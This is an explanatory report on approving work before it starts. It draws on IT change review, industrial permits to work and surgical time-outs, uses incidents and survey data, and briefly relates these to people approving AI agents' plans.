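# Approving work before it starts: IT change review, permits to work, surgical time-outs and AI agent plans

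## What a review before the work starts is for

A pre-execution review is a check by a person or group who can stop the work, change it or release it before it starts. IT departments, chemical plants and operating theatres have required such reviews for twenty years or more. In IT, the reviewer usually looks at a change ticket, which records what someone wants to alter in a live system. The process industries use a permit to work, a document that authorises named people to do a hazardous job at a stated place and time. Surgical teams take a time-out, pausing before the first incision to confirm aloud the patient, the procedure and the site. People who supervise AI agents now do something similar when they approve an agent's plan.

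### Three approved jobs that went wrong

In April 2022 engineers at Atlassian, which sells project-tracking software, set out to delete an obsolete app from customers' sites with an existing script. The script went through the company's standard peer review. According to Atlassian's (2022) post-incident account, the review focused on which endpoint the script called (the interface that would carry out the deletion) and how. It did not cover the list of identifiers that determined what the script would delete. The team requesting the deletion had supplied identifiers for whole customer sites instead of the app, and the interface accepted either kind without a warning. Testing in a staging environment, a test copy of the live system, could not expose the error because the identifiers did not exist there. A first live run on 30 sites succeeded because its identifiers dated from before the misunderstanding.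 The next run deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes, and some customers waited up to two weeks to get theirs back.

The pump case comes from the Ciniza oil refinery in New Mexico, where two mechanics arrived to repair a seal in April 2004. An operator wrote a work permit setting out the job and its safeguards, then moved the handle of the suction valve to what he thought was the closed position. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Oil Refinery Fire and Explosion* (2005) attributes the mistake to the handle, a removable wrench that someone had fitted the wrong way round. It lay across the pipe, which usually means a valve is closed, but the valve was open. The operator and one mechanic put their locks and tags on it. The other mechanic had noticed that the position indicator on the valve body showed open, but did not tell his co-workers. When the crew separated the pump from its casing, hot flammable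 liquid burst out and ignited, injuring six employees.

In December 2018 a Californian surgical team operated on the left knee of a 73-year-old man who had come in for surgery on the right. Patient Safety Solutions' *Wrong Knee Again!* (2025), a newsletter article, retells the case from a state health department report. The surgeon had initialed the right knee, but operating-room staff then put the tourniquet and drapes on the left leg before he came in. The team held a time-out, and the operating record shows "yes" for agreement on procedure, side and site, but nobody had checked for the initials. A recovery-room nurse discovered the error, and the initials were still visible on the right knee.

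### Where the practices came from

The permit has the longest history. *The Chemical Works Regulations, 1923*, in the Irish Statute Book, describes an early forerunner. Before anyone entered a tank, still, sewer or similar place that might hold dangerous gas, a responsible person had to examine it personally and certify in a book whether it was sealed off and free from danger. If it was not, anyone going in had to wear breathing apparatus and a life-belt with a rope held by a man outside, although the life-belt was not required if obstructions were likely to tangle the rope. The certificate therefore set the conditions for entry as well as stating whether the place was safe.

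Formal change review in IT spread with ITIL, a set of recommended practices developed by a British government computing agency and released in 1989. Many organisations adopted the change advisory board (CAB) from it, a group that meets to assess a proposed change and advise on it or approve it. Its members come from outside the team making the change.

The surgical time-out grew out of a wrong-leg amputation at a Florida hospital in 1995, which became national news. According to O'Leary's *The Universal Protocol* (2004), the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recommended a time-out in a 1998 alert, and reports of wrong-site operations then rose. O'Leary could not tell whether the errors or only the reports had become more common. Orthopaedic surgeons had meanwhile started a "Sign Your Site" campaign, and in 2003 the Commission brought them together with other professional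 bodies. The resulting Universal Protocol added the time-out to two earlier steps, verifying the documents and marking the site, according to AHRQ's *Patient Safety and Quality* (2008), a US government handbook for nurses. Hospitals have had to follow the protocol since July 2004 to keep their accreditation. The World Health Organization began its own surgical safety programme in 2007. The resulting checklist, described in WHO's *Patient safety* (2014), has pauses before anaesthesia, before the incision and before the team leaves the room.

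### The parts they share

The paperwork differs a good deal between a server room and an operating theatre, but the same six parts turn up in each.

| Part | IT change | Permit to work | Surgical time-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | The engineer or team that wants the change | Whoever needs the job done, often maintenance | The surgeon |
| Description | The change ticket, or the code itself | The permit, with the job, hazards and precautions | Patient, procedure and site, spoken aloud |
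| Reviewer | A colleague or a change advisory board | The issuing authority, the person who issues the permit | The surgical team |
| Point where work waits | Before the change reaches the live system | Before anyone opens or enters the equipment | Before the first incision |
| Release | Approval on the ticket | Signatures of the issuing authority and of the performing authority, who accepts the permit for those doing the work | Spoken agreement |
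| Record | The ticket and its approvals | The signed permit, kept on file | An entry in the operating record |

This is a review rather than an announcement because the work has to wait for it. The Universal Protocol, as reproduced in *Mark the site and take time out before surgery begins*, forbids the team to start until it has resolved every question or concern. WHO puts one person, often a nurse, in charge of the checklist and expects that person to keep the team from proceeding until it has dealt with each step. For permits, HSENI's *Safe maintenance permits to work in isolation*, guidance from Northern Ireland's safety regulator, allows maintenance to begin only after someone has defined safe procedures.

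The practices differ in how close the reviewer is to the work. In surgery the reviewers are the people about to operate, while a change advisory board may consist of people who have never seen the system. Permits fall in between, because the operator who issues one knows the plant and the mechanics who accept it know the repair. Permits also continue to apply after the work is released. HSE's *Permit to Work Systems*, British guidance for people assessing chemical sites, includes a check for a formal hand-back, in which the maintenance crew returns the equipment to its operators.

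### Catching errors, telling people, fixing responsibility

An approval catches mistakes, which is the purpose most people would name, but it also lets people know what is about to happen and establishes who is responsible.

DORA, a research programme on how organisations build and release software, says change approval has two main goals, to lower the risk of the change and to satisfy regulators. Regulators commonly require segregation of duties, meaning that someone other than the author must approve a change so that no individual controls the whole process. This second goal is about responsibility, and an organisation can meet it even if the reviewer finds no problems. Permits to work assign responsibility through signatures. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, has the people doing the job sign to show that they understand the risks and precautions, and an auditor can check for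 those signatures without technical knowledge of the job.

HSE also says permits help managers, supervisors, operators and the people doing the work communicate, and keep separate jobs from conflicting. It recommends displaying permits where staff can see which equipment is under maintenance or isolated (cut off from sources of energy and hazardous material). In IT, DORA finds change advisory boards good at announcing changes, but warns that people so far from a change may not understand its implications. It recommends keeping the boards for notification and coordination, and leaving detailed checking to the change author's colleagues and automated tests.

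Surgery offers a rare attempt to measure the benefit of sharing information before work starts separately from the benefit of catching errors. Zagarese, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *The surgical time-out*, observed 60 cardiac teams at two hospitals and counted how often the circulating nurse, who works outside the sterile area, had to leave the room for an instrument. A team that talks through its equipment beforehand should need fewer such trips. In teams that rated the time-out as more useful, the nurse did leave less often (a correlation of −0.42 across the 58 teams in the analysis). This evidence is thin, because staff gave their ratings after the operation, and a smooth operation may have raised their opinion of the time-out. Time-outs averaged about a minute, and the shortest took 14 seconds, but their length had almost no relation to the number of trips once the researchers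 adjusted for surgeon and hospital.

A review can fail to catch an error and still serve its other purposes. At Ciniza, the mechanics learned of the job from the permit, and the tags marked the pump as out of service and identified the operator who had vouched for the valve, but the valve was open. The tags even made the error harder to find, because the mechanics took them as one reason to believe that the operator had closed the valve. The California hospital likewise had a complete record of a time-out at 9:03 a.m. HSE's guidance warns that issuing a permit does not by itself make a job safe.

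An organisation that counts completed forms learns how well it documents responsibility, but little about errors. A manager who abolishes a review board because it never catches anything may find that other teams relied on it to learn what was changing that week.

### From a fault to stopped work

A review catches an error when the fault is present at the time of the review, the reviewers can see it, someone notices it, and the work then stops or changes. If any of these conditions isn't met, faulty work goes ahead.

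Even a flawless review before the work starts cannot find a mistake that nobody has made yet. *Doing the "Right" Things to Correct Wrong-Site Surgery* (2007), an article in the *Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory*, draws on 427 reports of wrong-site operations and near misses in the state over two and a half years. In one of them, a team held its time-out for a right-knee procedure before anyone had placed the leg in its holder. The surgeon then put the left leg in the holder and pushed a needle into the left knee before realising the mistake.

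Other faults already exist at the time of the review, but the reviewers can't see them. The same article describes a patient who lost a thyroid gland, apparently because a laboratory had switched two patients' results at dictation. A team reading that patient's chart aloud would have found it consistent. AHRQ's handbook cites a study by Kwaan and colleagues, who judged that the Universal Protocol could have prevented 62 percent of the wrong-site cases they examined. The others began with errors in the weeks before surgery, such as wrong documents or mislabelled X-ray reports. The 62 percent figure assumes that everyone follows the protocol, so it is best read as an upper limit.

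Atlassian's deletion is harder to classify. The wrong identifiers were in the script, but a reviewer would have had to look up what they referred to, and the review did not include that step. Whether a reviewer can see a fault depends partly on what information is available to compare the proposal with.

In the California case, the left knee had no initials on it, and anyone who looked could have seen that. One nurse said she did not see a mark during the time-out. The surgeon said he had not seen one either and had decided to proceed, adding that antiseptic commonly removed such marks. If he realized at the time that the mark was missing, he noticed the problem but did not stop. The refinery mechanic is a clearer example of this failure, because he saw the indicator and the job continued.

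*Mark My Limb*, a case from AHRQ PSNet, the same US agency's patient safety site, describes an error caught after the team had completed its time-out. A nurse was cleaning the patient's leg when the anaesthetist felt that something was wrong, checked the chart, found that it was the wrong leg and stopped the procedure. The time-out should not be credited with the catch, because it was over before the nurse began cleaning the leg.

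A review stops a faulty job only if the fault is visible at the review, reviewers notice it, and work stops as a result, so the rates for these three steps multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 percent of faults are visible, reviewers notice half of those, and work stops for 90 percent of what they notice. The review then stops 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 27 percent of faulty jobs. Making reviewers more willing to speak up can raise that to 30 percent at most. Showing them more of what could be wrong, or getting them to look harder, could raise it much further.

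In terms of this chain, a review has become a formality when people still hold it and record it but it no longer affects whether faulty work goes ahead. Boredom and haste may cause this, but even a serious, unhurried meeting is a formality if the faulty proposals come out of it unchanged. Patient Safety Solutions asks whether the wrong-knee time-out was an isolated failure or the way that hospital's teams routinely did them, and one case cannot settle that. A run of approvals without a single objection is just as ambiguous, since the reviewers could have stopped looking or the proposals could have been sound. Because a formality may still inform people and establish who is responsible, an organisation can have good reasons to keep one and little occasion to notice that the review has become one.

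### AI agents and their plans

An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps by using tools, such as those for running commands, editing files, querying a database or sending messages. A company might now ask an agent to delete an old app from several hundred customer sites. Some agents can first show a person an agent plan, which lists the steps they propose to take, and wait for approval before acting. As in older kinds of review, there is a proposer, here the agent, and a description of the work, here the plan. Approving such plans is new, but the older reviews have existed long enough to produce accident investigations, hospital incident reports and studies by researchers who observed and timed them. Much of that material concerns people deciding, often in a hurry, whether to let work go ahead based on someone else's description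 of it, so it is a natural place to look for evidence about what a person approving an agent's plan is likely to catch.

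## Taking an IT change from ticket to approval

IT change review is the older form of review closest in subject to approving an agent's plan, since an agent that edits files or deletes records is changing a computer system. AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4*, written for users of Amazon's cloud service, quotes ITIL's definition of a change as adding, modifying or removing anything that could directly or indirectly affect a service. This includes both a new version of a banking app and a single altered setting. Nobody can review all of that, so an organisation first has to decide what to control. EDUCAUSE's *IT Change Management* (2018), a guide for university IT departments, recommends weighing the benefit of controlling changes to an item against the effort. Its examples of items include servers, software, policies, contracts and documentation.

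ITIL now calls the process change enablement. Earlier versions used "change management" and "change control", and the software company BMC sees the new name as a sign that ITIL favours less rigid ways of working. ITIL Version 5, released in January 2026, keeps the name. The glossary in ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Management Practices Explained* defines change enablement as ensuring that people assess risks properly, authorising changes to proceed and managing a schedule of changes. The definition's stated aim is for as many changes as possible to succeed, and it does not mention a board.

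### What goes on the ticket

The procedure starts when an engineer, or whoever else wants the change, fills in a ticket. The internal rules of Swedbank, a large Swedish bank, show roughly what is needed. They required a formal change request, a specification of what the change should achieve, an assessment of its risks and impact, a recovery plan and a formal approval. *Remark and administrative fine* (2023), a decision by Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, lists these requirements and penalises the bank for a change that met none of them.

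The ticket below is invented, for a job like Atlassian's.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Delete the retired Team Calendar app from customer sites |
| Author | P. Nowak, platform team |
| Reason | A newer app replaced Team Calendar in March. The old code still needs security patches. |
| What will change | A script deletes 412 installations of the app. The sites themselves stay. |
| Targets | File with 412 identifiers. A database lookup on 11 May returned the type "app installation" for all 412. |
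| Type | Normal |
| Risk | Failure unlikely, but damage severe because the deletion is permanent. Overall rating: high. |
| Tests | The script ran on five test sites without errors. The test system does not hold the live identifiers. |
| Timing | Tuesday 19 May, 02:00. Ten sites first, the other 402 a day later. |
| When to stop | Any site fails to load, or any identifier returns an error. |
| How to undo it | Restore the app from the nightly backup. A trial on one test site took 25 minutes. |
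| Approvals | Code: J. Ortiz, platform team. Release: change advisory board, 14 May. |
| Outcome | Blank until after the change |

The entry for targets deals with the fault that Atlassian's reviewers missed. It states what kind of thing the identifiers refer to and how the author checked. Without it, a reviewer could not tell from the 412 identifiers alone whether they referred to apps or whole sites.

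Under the recovery plan, restoring a site takes 25 minutes, so restoring all 412 one after another would take a little over seven days. A reviewer who notices this could ask for smaller batches, or for a way to restore many sites at once, before approving the job. According to the ticket, the test system also lacks the live identifiers, so a successful test wouldn't show whether the list is right.

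### Sorting changes by type and risk

British financial firms in one large sample made an average of 35,000 changes each to their live systems in 2019, or almost 100 a day, according to King's *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents*. Organisations cope with such numbers by sorting changes into types, and most use ITIL's categories of standard, normal and emergency changes.

A standard change, such as adding storage to a server, is routine and low-risk and follows a documented procedure. EDUCAUSE explains that a change authority, typically the board, approves the procedure in advance, so nobody needs further approval to carry it out. This saves a lot of time, but the approval covers only the procedure, and the inputs can differ between runs, as they did with Atlassian's script. A sensible pre-approval therefore also states which inputs it covers, for example a maximum number of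 sites.

Each normal change is assessed, scheduled and authorised individually. *Change Enablement*, a procedure from Metro State, an American university, makes the depth of the assessment proportional to the risk. Emergency changes, such as repairing a major outage, cannot wait, so a smaller group usually decides on them. The Government of British Columbia's *Change Management* (2020) recommends forming an emergency board from members of the ordinary one. It also has the ordinary board approve standard changes, so organisations differ in how they use these types.

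Many organisations rate risk by combining how likely a change is to fail with how much damage a failure would do. The deletion in the example gets a high rating because it is hard to reverse, even though the script is simple. Timing matters too. Swedbank's board had to consider whether a proposed date clashed with salary payments, and how a failed change would affect online and mobile banking. The bank sent changes to the board if they were scheduled outside the service window, the period set aside for such work.

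A change's author usually proposes its risk rating, and a low rating means a shorter wait. If an organisation relies on authors' ratings alone, some risky changes will probably be classed as routine. DORA advises analysing changes continuously to flag high-risk ones early, so that reviewers can give them more attention. It lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, because reviewers then have too little time for the few that need concentration.

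### Who approves, and how the board meets

In ITIL 4, the "change authority" is whoever decides on a change. According to Atlassian, which sells software for the process, this may be a senior manager, a change advisory board or a single peer reviewer. Atlassian also quotes ITIL 4's description of decentralised approval as common practice in fast-moving organisations. ITIL therefore no longer requires every change to go before a board.

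DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) names the payment card industry's security standard and a risk framework for US federal agencies as sources of the rule that nobody approves their own change. It argues that teams can meet this requirement without a board. A colleague reviews the code before it joins the shared version, and the version control system, which stores every revision, records who wrote it and who approved it. Teams can also add automatic limits, such as blocking a change that would raise storage costs above a threshold, even if a colleague has approved it.

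Forrester, a research and advisory firm, describes board meetings unflatteringly. Representatives from across the organisation go through a list of proposed changes, and each can ask questions and challenge the approach. They also examine failed changes in detail. The meeting can last for hours, and it may take place every day in an organisation that wants to release software faster. Under the British Columbia guidance, the organisation's change manager chairs the meeting.

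Even in a long meeting, a board often has little time for each change. If it has 30 tickets and two hours, it can spend four minutes on each. In that time, reviewers may notice that two teams plan to work on the same database on Saturday night, but someone from another department is unlikely to find a wrong value in a script unless the author has put the relevant evidence on the ticket.

### Release and review afterwards

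An approved change goes on the schedule. The engineer carries it out during the agreed period, watches the system and follows the recovery plan if something goes wrong. In an emergency, people commonly do the repair first and complete the record later. DORA would prefer organisations to make the regular process fast enough for emergencies too, so that they don't need an exception that people can abuse.

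After the work, the author or change manager records whether the change succeeded. An organisation needs these records to calculate its change failure rate, the share of changes that cause an incident or have to be repaired or reversed. A board can also use them to compare its approvals with what happened. An organisation could reach a failure rate of zero by making no changes, and Forrester's *The New Change Management* warns that pursuing zero in isolation can be destructive.

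### The Swedbank outage of 2022

On the evening of 28 April 2022, Swedbank customers began to see account balances that were too low. The bank had changed one of its most critical systems, which 49 services depended on, including online and mobile banking. It needed the change to report information under new EU sanctions by 27 May. Somebody set the system's parameters incorrectly, and about 1.7 million deposits to 1.1 million accounts stopped.

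Almost 960,000 customers had incorrect balances, and about 160,000 could not make payments, at the time of the month when most Swedes are paid. The repairs delayed 2.1 million payments and made some customers' cash deposits appear twice, so those customers could spend money they did not have. The bank considered the technical errors resolved on 4 May.

Swedbank's rules covered every change to its live systems. The board should have assessed this one because it took place outside the service window, but it did not. Nobody had prepared a risk assessment or a recovery plan either. The outside supplier that developed the system had earlier expressed at least some uncertainty about the change, and the bank did not tell the supplier that it was going ahead.

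The board might not have caught the wrong parameter, because its members might not have known the correct value. They would have been much more likely to notice the missing recovery plan, the supplier's doubts and the approaching payday. Even if a review had missed the error, it might therefore have led to a better date and a quicker repair. Swedbank told the regulator that ignoring the procedure had probably slowed the bank's analysis of the incident and increased the impact.

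Swedbank nevertheless argued that it had adequate policies, and that several layers of internal checks, as well as external auditors, made sure staff followed them. Finansinspektionen answered that good procedures are not enough if compliance is poorly checked, and that none of the bank's mechanisms had caught the deviation. The regulator fined Swedbank 850 million kronor, 12 percent of the legal maximum, and treated the breach as a single event because it had no evidence of a wider pattern.

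Swedbank's employees had been able to assess the change, decide on it and carry it out without involving anyone more senior. After the outage, the bank introduced more extensive yearly training and began building a system function to ensure that staff follow the procedure. The function is more reliable than the training because it does not depend on people remembering the rule or having time for it when a deadline is near.

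Kosli, which sells software for automating change controls, calls the regulator's reasoning circular because fining the bank for not following a procedure it had said it would follow does not show that the procedure reduces risk. Kosli has a commercial interest in replacing manual procedures, but the objection is sound. One unreviewed change that went wrong does not show how many reviewed changes go wrong, or how many more would go wrong without the review.

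### How often changes fail, and what boards reject

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had much better data for this. In February 2021 it published a review of more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms had made to their live systems in 2019, supplemented by questionnaires and workshops. Out-Law News' *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* reports that 1.6 percent of changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8 percent of major changes, which firms considered high in risk or impact, and 1.5 percent of emergency changes.

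These percentages probably refer to fewer than a million changes. The FCA counted 13,767 incidents, which is 1.6 percent of about 860,000 changes, or 890,000 at most allowing for rounding. Other figures from the review give a similar total. Customer-facing incidents made up 14 percent of all incidents, or about 80 per firm, which implies 24 firms. At King's average of 35,000 changes each, these firms would have made about 840,000. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) mentions a larger set of 20,000 incidents, so the FCA may have left out some changes and incidents when it calculated the rates. The percentages are still usable, but multiplying them by a million would overstate the number of incidents.

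The rate for major changes is based on 2,600 incidents, which implies about 68,000 major changes. Major changes made up 8 percent of all changes and caused 19 percent of the incidents. The remaining changes failed about 1.4 percent of the time, so a major change was nearly three times as likely to fail as other changes. Some accounts, including one by the law firm HSF Kramer (2021), compare major changes with "standard" ones. But The Full FX's *FCA Highlights Risks of Technological Change* quotes the FCA as comparing them with "other change types", a much wider group than the pre-approved changes that ITIL calls standard.

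About four fifths of the incidents came from changes that were not major, so even a perfect board would not have prevented them if it reviewed only major changes. These incidents may have done less damage on average, but they show why an organisation needs a reliable way to check smaller changes. Failures caused by changes also tend to be serious. According to Simmons & Simmons, changes were the root cause of 7.4 percent of customer-facing incidents, but of 24 percent of those that firms classed as high-severity.

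The FCA found that change advisory boards (CABs) had approved over 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed, and that some had not rejected one all year. The regulator wrote that this "raises questions over the effectiveness of CABs as an assurance mechanism" (quoted in Johnston, 2021, *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes*). Osborne Clarke's *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021) calls this rubber-stamping, but the high approval rate could also mean that the proposals were good. People at the FCA's workshops recommended choosing board members more carefully, so that they check requests thoroughly.

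The FCA also suggested that boards may act as a kind of flight control. Such a board might schedule changes so that they do not interfere with each other, without inspecting the changes themselves. Its approval rate would then matter less than the number of clashes it prevents. However, other people in the firm may think the board has inspected a change, and so check it less carefully themselves.

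Emergency changes failed slightly less often than changes overall, even though people often make them under time pressure and without the usual checks. The FCA suggested that staff are more aware of risk in an emergency. Another possible explanation it gave is that an incident is already open when they make the change, in which case some failed repairs may have been recorded under that incident instead of as new ones. The 1.5 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that changes do just as well without a full review.

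The review also found some evidence for formal change management. Firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had a lower proportion of incidents than firms with newer ones. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, firms that managed risk continuously were more successful than those that did so periodically or as needed. Smaller and more frequent releases were also associated with higher success rates.

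Such comparisons cannot isolate the effect of governance. Moyle, Traill and Tyndall (2021) point out that many of the factors occur together. Firms that made changes more often, for instance, also used more cloud services and less old technology. A firm that has had the same arrangements for years may also be stable and well funded. The data still make it hard to argue either that governance is useless or that a board's approval means much.

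### Peer review and automated tests instead of a board

The peer review that DORA prefers happens when an engineer submits code, while the change is still small. Software then combines the change with everyone else's work and tests the result, a process called continuous integration. Once the change is live, monitoring software looks for errors so that the team can quickly repair or reverse the change. Besides coordinating, the board helps teams improve how they release software and takes on broader questions, such as whether to launch a product early despite a greater risk to the business.

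DORA suggests judging progress by the share of changes that need manual approval and how long they wait for it. Breaking both figures down by risk is useful because a two-day wait may be reasonable for replacing a payment system but too long for correcting a spelling mistake.

The case against boards rests largely on the 2019 survey. DORA recruited almost 1,000 respondents through mailing lists, social media and the respondents' own networks. It asked how often their organisations released software, how long code took to reach users, how quickly they recovered from incidents and what share of changes failed. It then sorted respondents into four groups based on their answers. The "elite" group, 20 percent of respondents, could release several times a day. The low performers, 12 percent, released between once a month and once every six months, and typically reported that 46 to 60 percent of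 their changes failed.

Respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers if significant changes needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager. They were 1.8 times as likely to be in the elite group if they knew the steps in the approval process and were confident of getting through them in good time. An organisation that cannot abolish its board, perhaps because of a regulator, can still act on the second result by explaining the process better.

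Even with a ratio of 2.6, the great majority of organisations with a board could be outside the low-performing group. If half of the respondents worked under outside approval, for example, about 17 percent of that half would be low performers, compared with 7 percent of the other half.

DORA also looked for a link between formal approval and fewer failed changes, but found no evidence of one. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, had reported the same from earlier surveys. In the passage Johnston quotes, outside approval is correlated with slower delivery and recovery but not with the failure rate. One sentence in the 2019 report describes heavyweight approval as "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would normally mean fewer failures. This is probably a slip, because the next paragraph reports no evidence of this benefit and calls that consistent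 with earlier research.

#### Why approval might make changes riskier

DORA's explanation is that waiting for approval causes changes to pile up and go live together. A team that finishes five changes a day, with a board that meets every ten working days, would release fifty at once. If the system then breaks, the engineers have fifty possible causes to investigate, compared with five if they released daily, and reversing the release also removes the changes that worked. DORA tested whether more approvals went with a slower process and larger, less frequent releases and, through these, a higher failure rate. It reported that the data supported this. It warns of a vicious circle in which organisations respond to failures by adding approvals, which lead to larger releases and more failures.

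This explanation does not fit easily with the lack of correlation between outside approval and failure. If boards cause larger releases, and larger releases fail more often, organisations with boards should have more failures. Boards may catch enough faults to offset the extra risk, or both effects may exist but be too small for the survey to detect.

The DORA survey could easily miss a reduction in failures, because respondents chose their failure rate from six bands, the lowest of which ran from 0 to 15 percent. All the failure rates in the FCA's review would fall into that band. If a board at one of those firms had cut the failure rate for major changes from 8 percent to 4, its staff would have given the same answer before and after. "No evidence of fewer failures" therefore does not rule out a reduction that a bank would consider well worth having.

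Cause and effect may also run the other way. DORA surveyed people at a single point in time, and DORA itself notes that organisations often add approvals after problems with their releases. A company with frequent outages might set up a board in response and then appear in the survey as a poor performer with a board. Company size is another complication. Companies with more than 5,000 employees performed worse in the survey, and DORA thinks the reasons include tightly connected systems as well as heavy controls. Most respondents were also familiar with DevOps, an approach that favours frequent, automated releases, and some may already have had a low opinion of boards.

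The delay is the best-supported part of the case, since waiting for a meeting takes time in any organisation. The surveys also provide no evidence that a board reduces failures. *Accelerate* goes further and calls outside approval worse than no approval process, but a survey of this kind cannot show that the approval caused the poor results.

#### Good change management without a board for everything

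Forrester's research on technology operations found that effective change management was strongly correlated with availability, the share of time that a service is working. This only appears to contradict DORA's result, because Forrester also found that sending every change to a board regardless of risk, as many organisations still did, had no correlation with availability, business results or the failure rate.

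The results are compatible, because organisations can have a careful process in which most changes never reach a board. Forrester objects to people who cite DORA's work as proof that change management is useless. In its view, DORA compared centralised with decentralised approval, and anyone who tracks failed changes already has a change process. Forrester's own correlation may run the other way, because people at a company with few outages are likely to consider its change process effective for that reason.

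Forrester also found that organisations adopting agile methods, which use short cycles and small steps, were more likely to regard their change process as essential for coordination. This agrees with the FCA's idea of flight control. Teams that make changes more often are more likely to interfere with each other's work, so they need coordination even if they don't want a committee to review their code.

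### Approval when AI writes much of the code

DORA's recommended process depends on colleagues having time to read each other's changes, and AI tools now produce many more changes to read. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025), in which DORA's leader summarises the programme's research for that year, reported that AI improved throughput, often while reducing stability. Google Cloud (2025), where DORA is based, attributes this to weaknesses later in the process, saying that a larger volume of changes leads to instability without strong automated tests, good version control and fast feedback. Harvey told TechTarget that the gains were definitely an improvement, but "not a huge improvement".

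DORA followed this in May 2026 with a report on the financial return from AI. *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (DevOps Paradox, 2026), a podcast, summarises the report as a warning that AI adds to the disorder in organisations without clear workflows and strong reviews. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026), a blog post, reports that the change failure rate in DORA's model rises from 5 to 6 percent after a company adopts AI. Because the higher rate also applies to more changes, a team that went from 100 changes a month to 200 would go from 5 failures to 12.

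The blog post also reports two far more alarming figures, a 242 percent rise in incidents per pull request (a proposed code change submitted for review) and a rise of nearly 60 percent in monthly incidents. Both could describe the same teams only if the number of pull requests fell by more than half, but the post reports that teams were completing more work. The figures probably come from different samples, so combining them would not give a reliable estimate of the effect of AI.

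*AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a study by the software company JetBrains in which teams reported strain on their reviews and concerns about reliability. In the conference talk *AI is an Amplifier*, Harvey (2026) also treats code review as a bottleneck that engineering leaders have to move beyond.

Peer review can therefore cause the same delay that DORA criticised boards for causing. If a team can read 20 changes a day and its tools help it write 40, the queue grows by 20 every day. The team can then either release larger batches later or approve changes that nobody has read properly. More automated testing would leave less to check by hand, and sorting changes by risk would let reviewers focus on those where a mistake would do the most damage. Both measures require someone to decide in advance which changes are safe to release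 unread, much as a board does when it approves a standard change.

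## Issuing, running and closing a permit to work

A permit to work stays in force while the job is under way, and people sign it again when they pass the job to another shift or finish it. A change advisory board, by contrast, usually has little to do between approving a change and hearing how it went. The standard British account of permits to work is HSE's *Guidance on permit-to-work systems* (2005), which the petroleum and chemical industries know by its series code, HSG250.

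In this invented example, valve V-204 has started to leak on the pipe that carries hexane, a highly flammable solvent, from storage tank T-12 to pump P-7. The pipe is 80 millimetres wide, operates at 4 bar and runs through a crowded pump bay. Fitters have to unbolt the valve and install a new one while the rest of the plant keeps running.

### Who signs, and why it takes several people

| Role | In the example | Part in the job |
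|---|---|---|
| Originator | Maintenance planner | Asks for the work |
| Issuing authority | Shift supervisor in operations | Settles the precautions and issues the permit |
| Area authority | Operator in charge of the pump bay | Controls what else happens there |
| Isolating authority | Second operator | Closes, locks and tags the valves |
| Site checker | Third operator | Inspects the site for the issuing authority |
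| Performing authority | Lead fitter | Accepts the permit for the people doing the job |
| Permit users | Two fitters | Replace the valve |

These names follow HSG250, but sites vary, and on a small site one person may hold several roles. But nobody may issue a permit to themselves, so the operators, who know the plant, and the fitters, who know the repair, have to explain their parts of the job to each other. For especially dangerous work, HSE wants a second person to authorise the permit. On this site, the operations manager also has to sign before anyone opens a pipe that has held flammable liquid.

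Isolation, the work of cutting V-204 off from the hexane, needs a similar division. Henderson, Hunter and Embrey (2017) point out in *Human Factors Issues in Control of Work Systems* that if one person both plans an isolation and carries it out, nobody else is likely to notice that it is on the wrong valve. They collected examples from about ten years of consultancy at hazardous sites but didn't count them, so their paper is good evidence of how safeguards fail but not of how often.

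In a hypothetical example, an operator isolates the wrong valve once in 200 jobs, and a separate checker catches nine out of ten of these mistakes, so one in 2,000 jobs goes ahead with the wrong valve isolated. If the checker stands beside the operator and trusts the same misreading of a label, the rate could stay close to one in 200. Henderson and colleagues therefore recommend that someone in a different role do the check at a different time. They describe an incident in which the operating team had understood the check as a joint task, with one person looking at the item and the other signing.

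The division of roles is hardest to keep up at night. If an important pump fails at 3 a.m. and too few people are on duty to fill every role, one of them may be tempted to do everything. Many companies also allow "own isolations", where a technician isolates and tests something simple alone, and staff may stretch this category to cover a bigger job. If a manager then praises the quick repair, other staff have reason to treat the rule as optional.

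### Writing the permit

The planner requests the job, and the shift supervisor and lead fitter assess its risks and choose the right type of permit. Unbolting a valve is usually cold work, but if the bolts have seized and the fitters want to use a grinder, they need a hot work permit because sparks could ignite vapour. HSE lists the wrong type of permit and wrong information about the work among the possible causes of a major accident.

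Under HSG250, the permit form should identify the equipment, the task and its limits, and give the hazards, precautions and period of validity. It should also give the numbers of related permits and of isolation certificates, which list the points where operators have cut the equipment off.

| Item | Vague entry | Usable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Valve on solvent line | Valve V-204, on the 80 mm hexane line from tank T-12 to pump P-7, ground level of pump bay |
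| Task and limits | Repair as required | Unbolt V-204 and fit a new valve of the same type with new gaskets. No cutting, grinding or welding. No work on other joints. |
| Duration | Today | 3 June, 08:00 to 18:00 |
| Hazards | Flammable | Hexane may remain in the low point beside V-204. Its vapour ignites at room temperature. |
| Precautions | Isolate and drain, usual protective equipment | Isolation certificate 118. Drain the line and flush it with nitrogen. Test for gas before loosening the first bolt, then every hour. Goggles and solvent-proof gloves. |
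| Interacting jobs | Check with control room | Permit 619, welding a handrail above the pump bay. No welding until the hexane line is back in service. |

A fitter could follow every vague entry and still remove the wrong valve. A reviewer also could not tell from "isolate and drain" which valves should be closed. The identifiers in Atlassian's script caused a similar problem.

A longer permit is not necessarily better. HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?* suggests that one side of A4 may be enough, and advises balancing routine reminders, such as those about protective equipment, against the job's particular hazards. A fitter who has to read twelve lines about helmets and tidiness may miss the warning about hexane in the low point.

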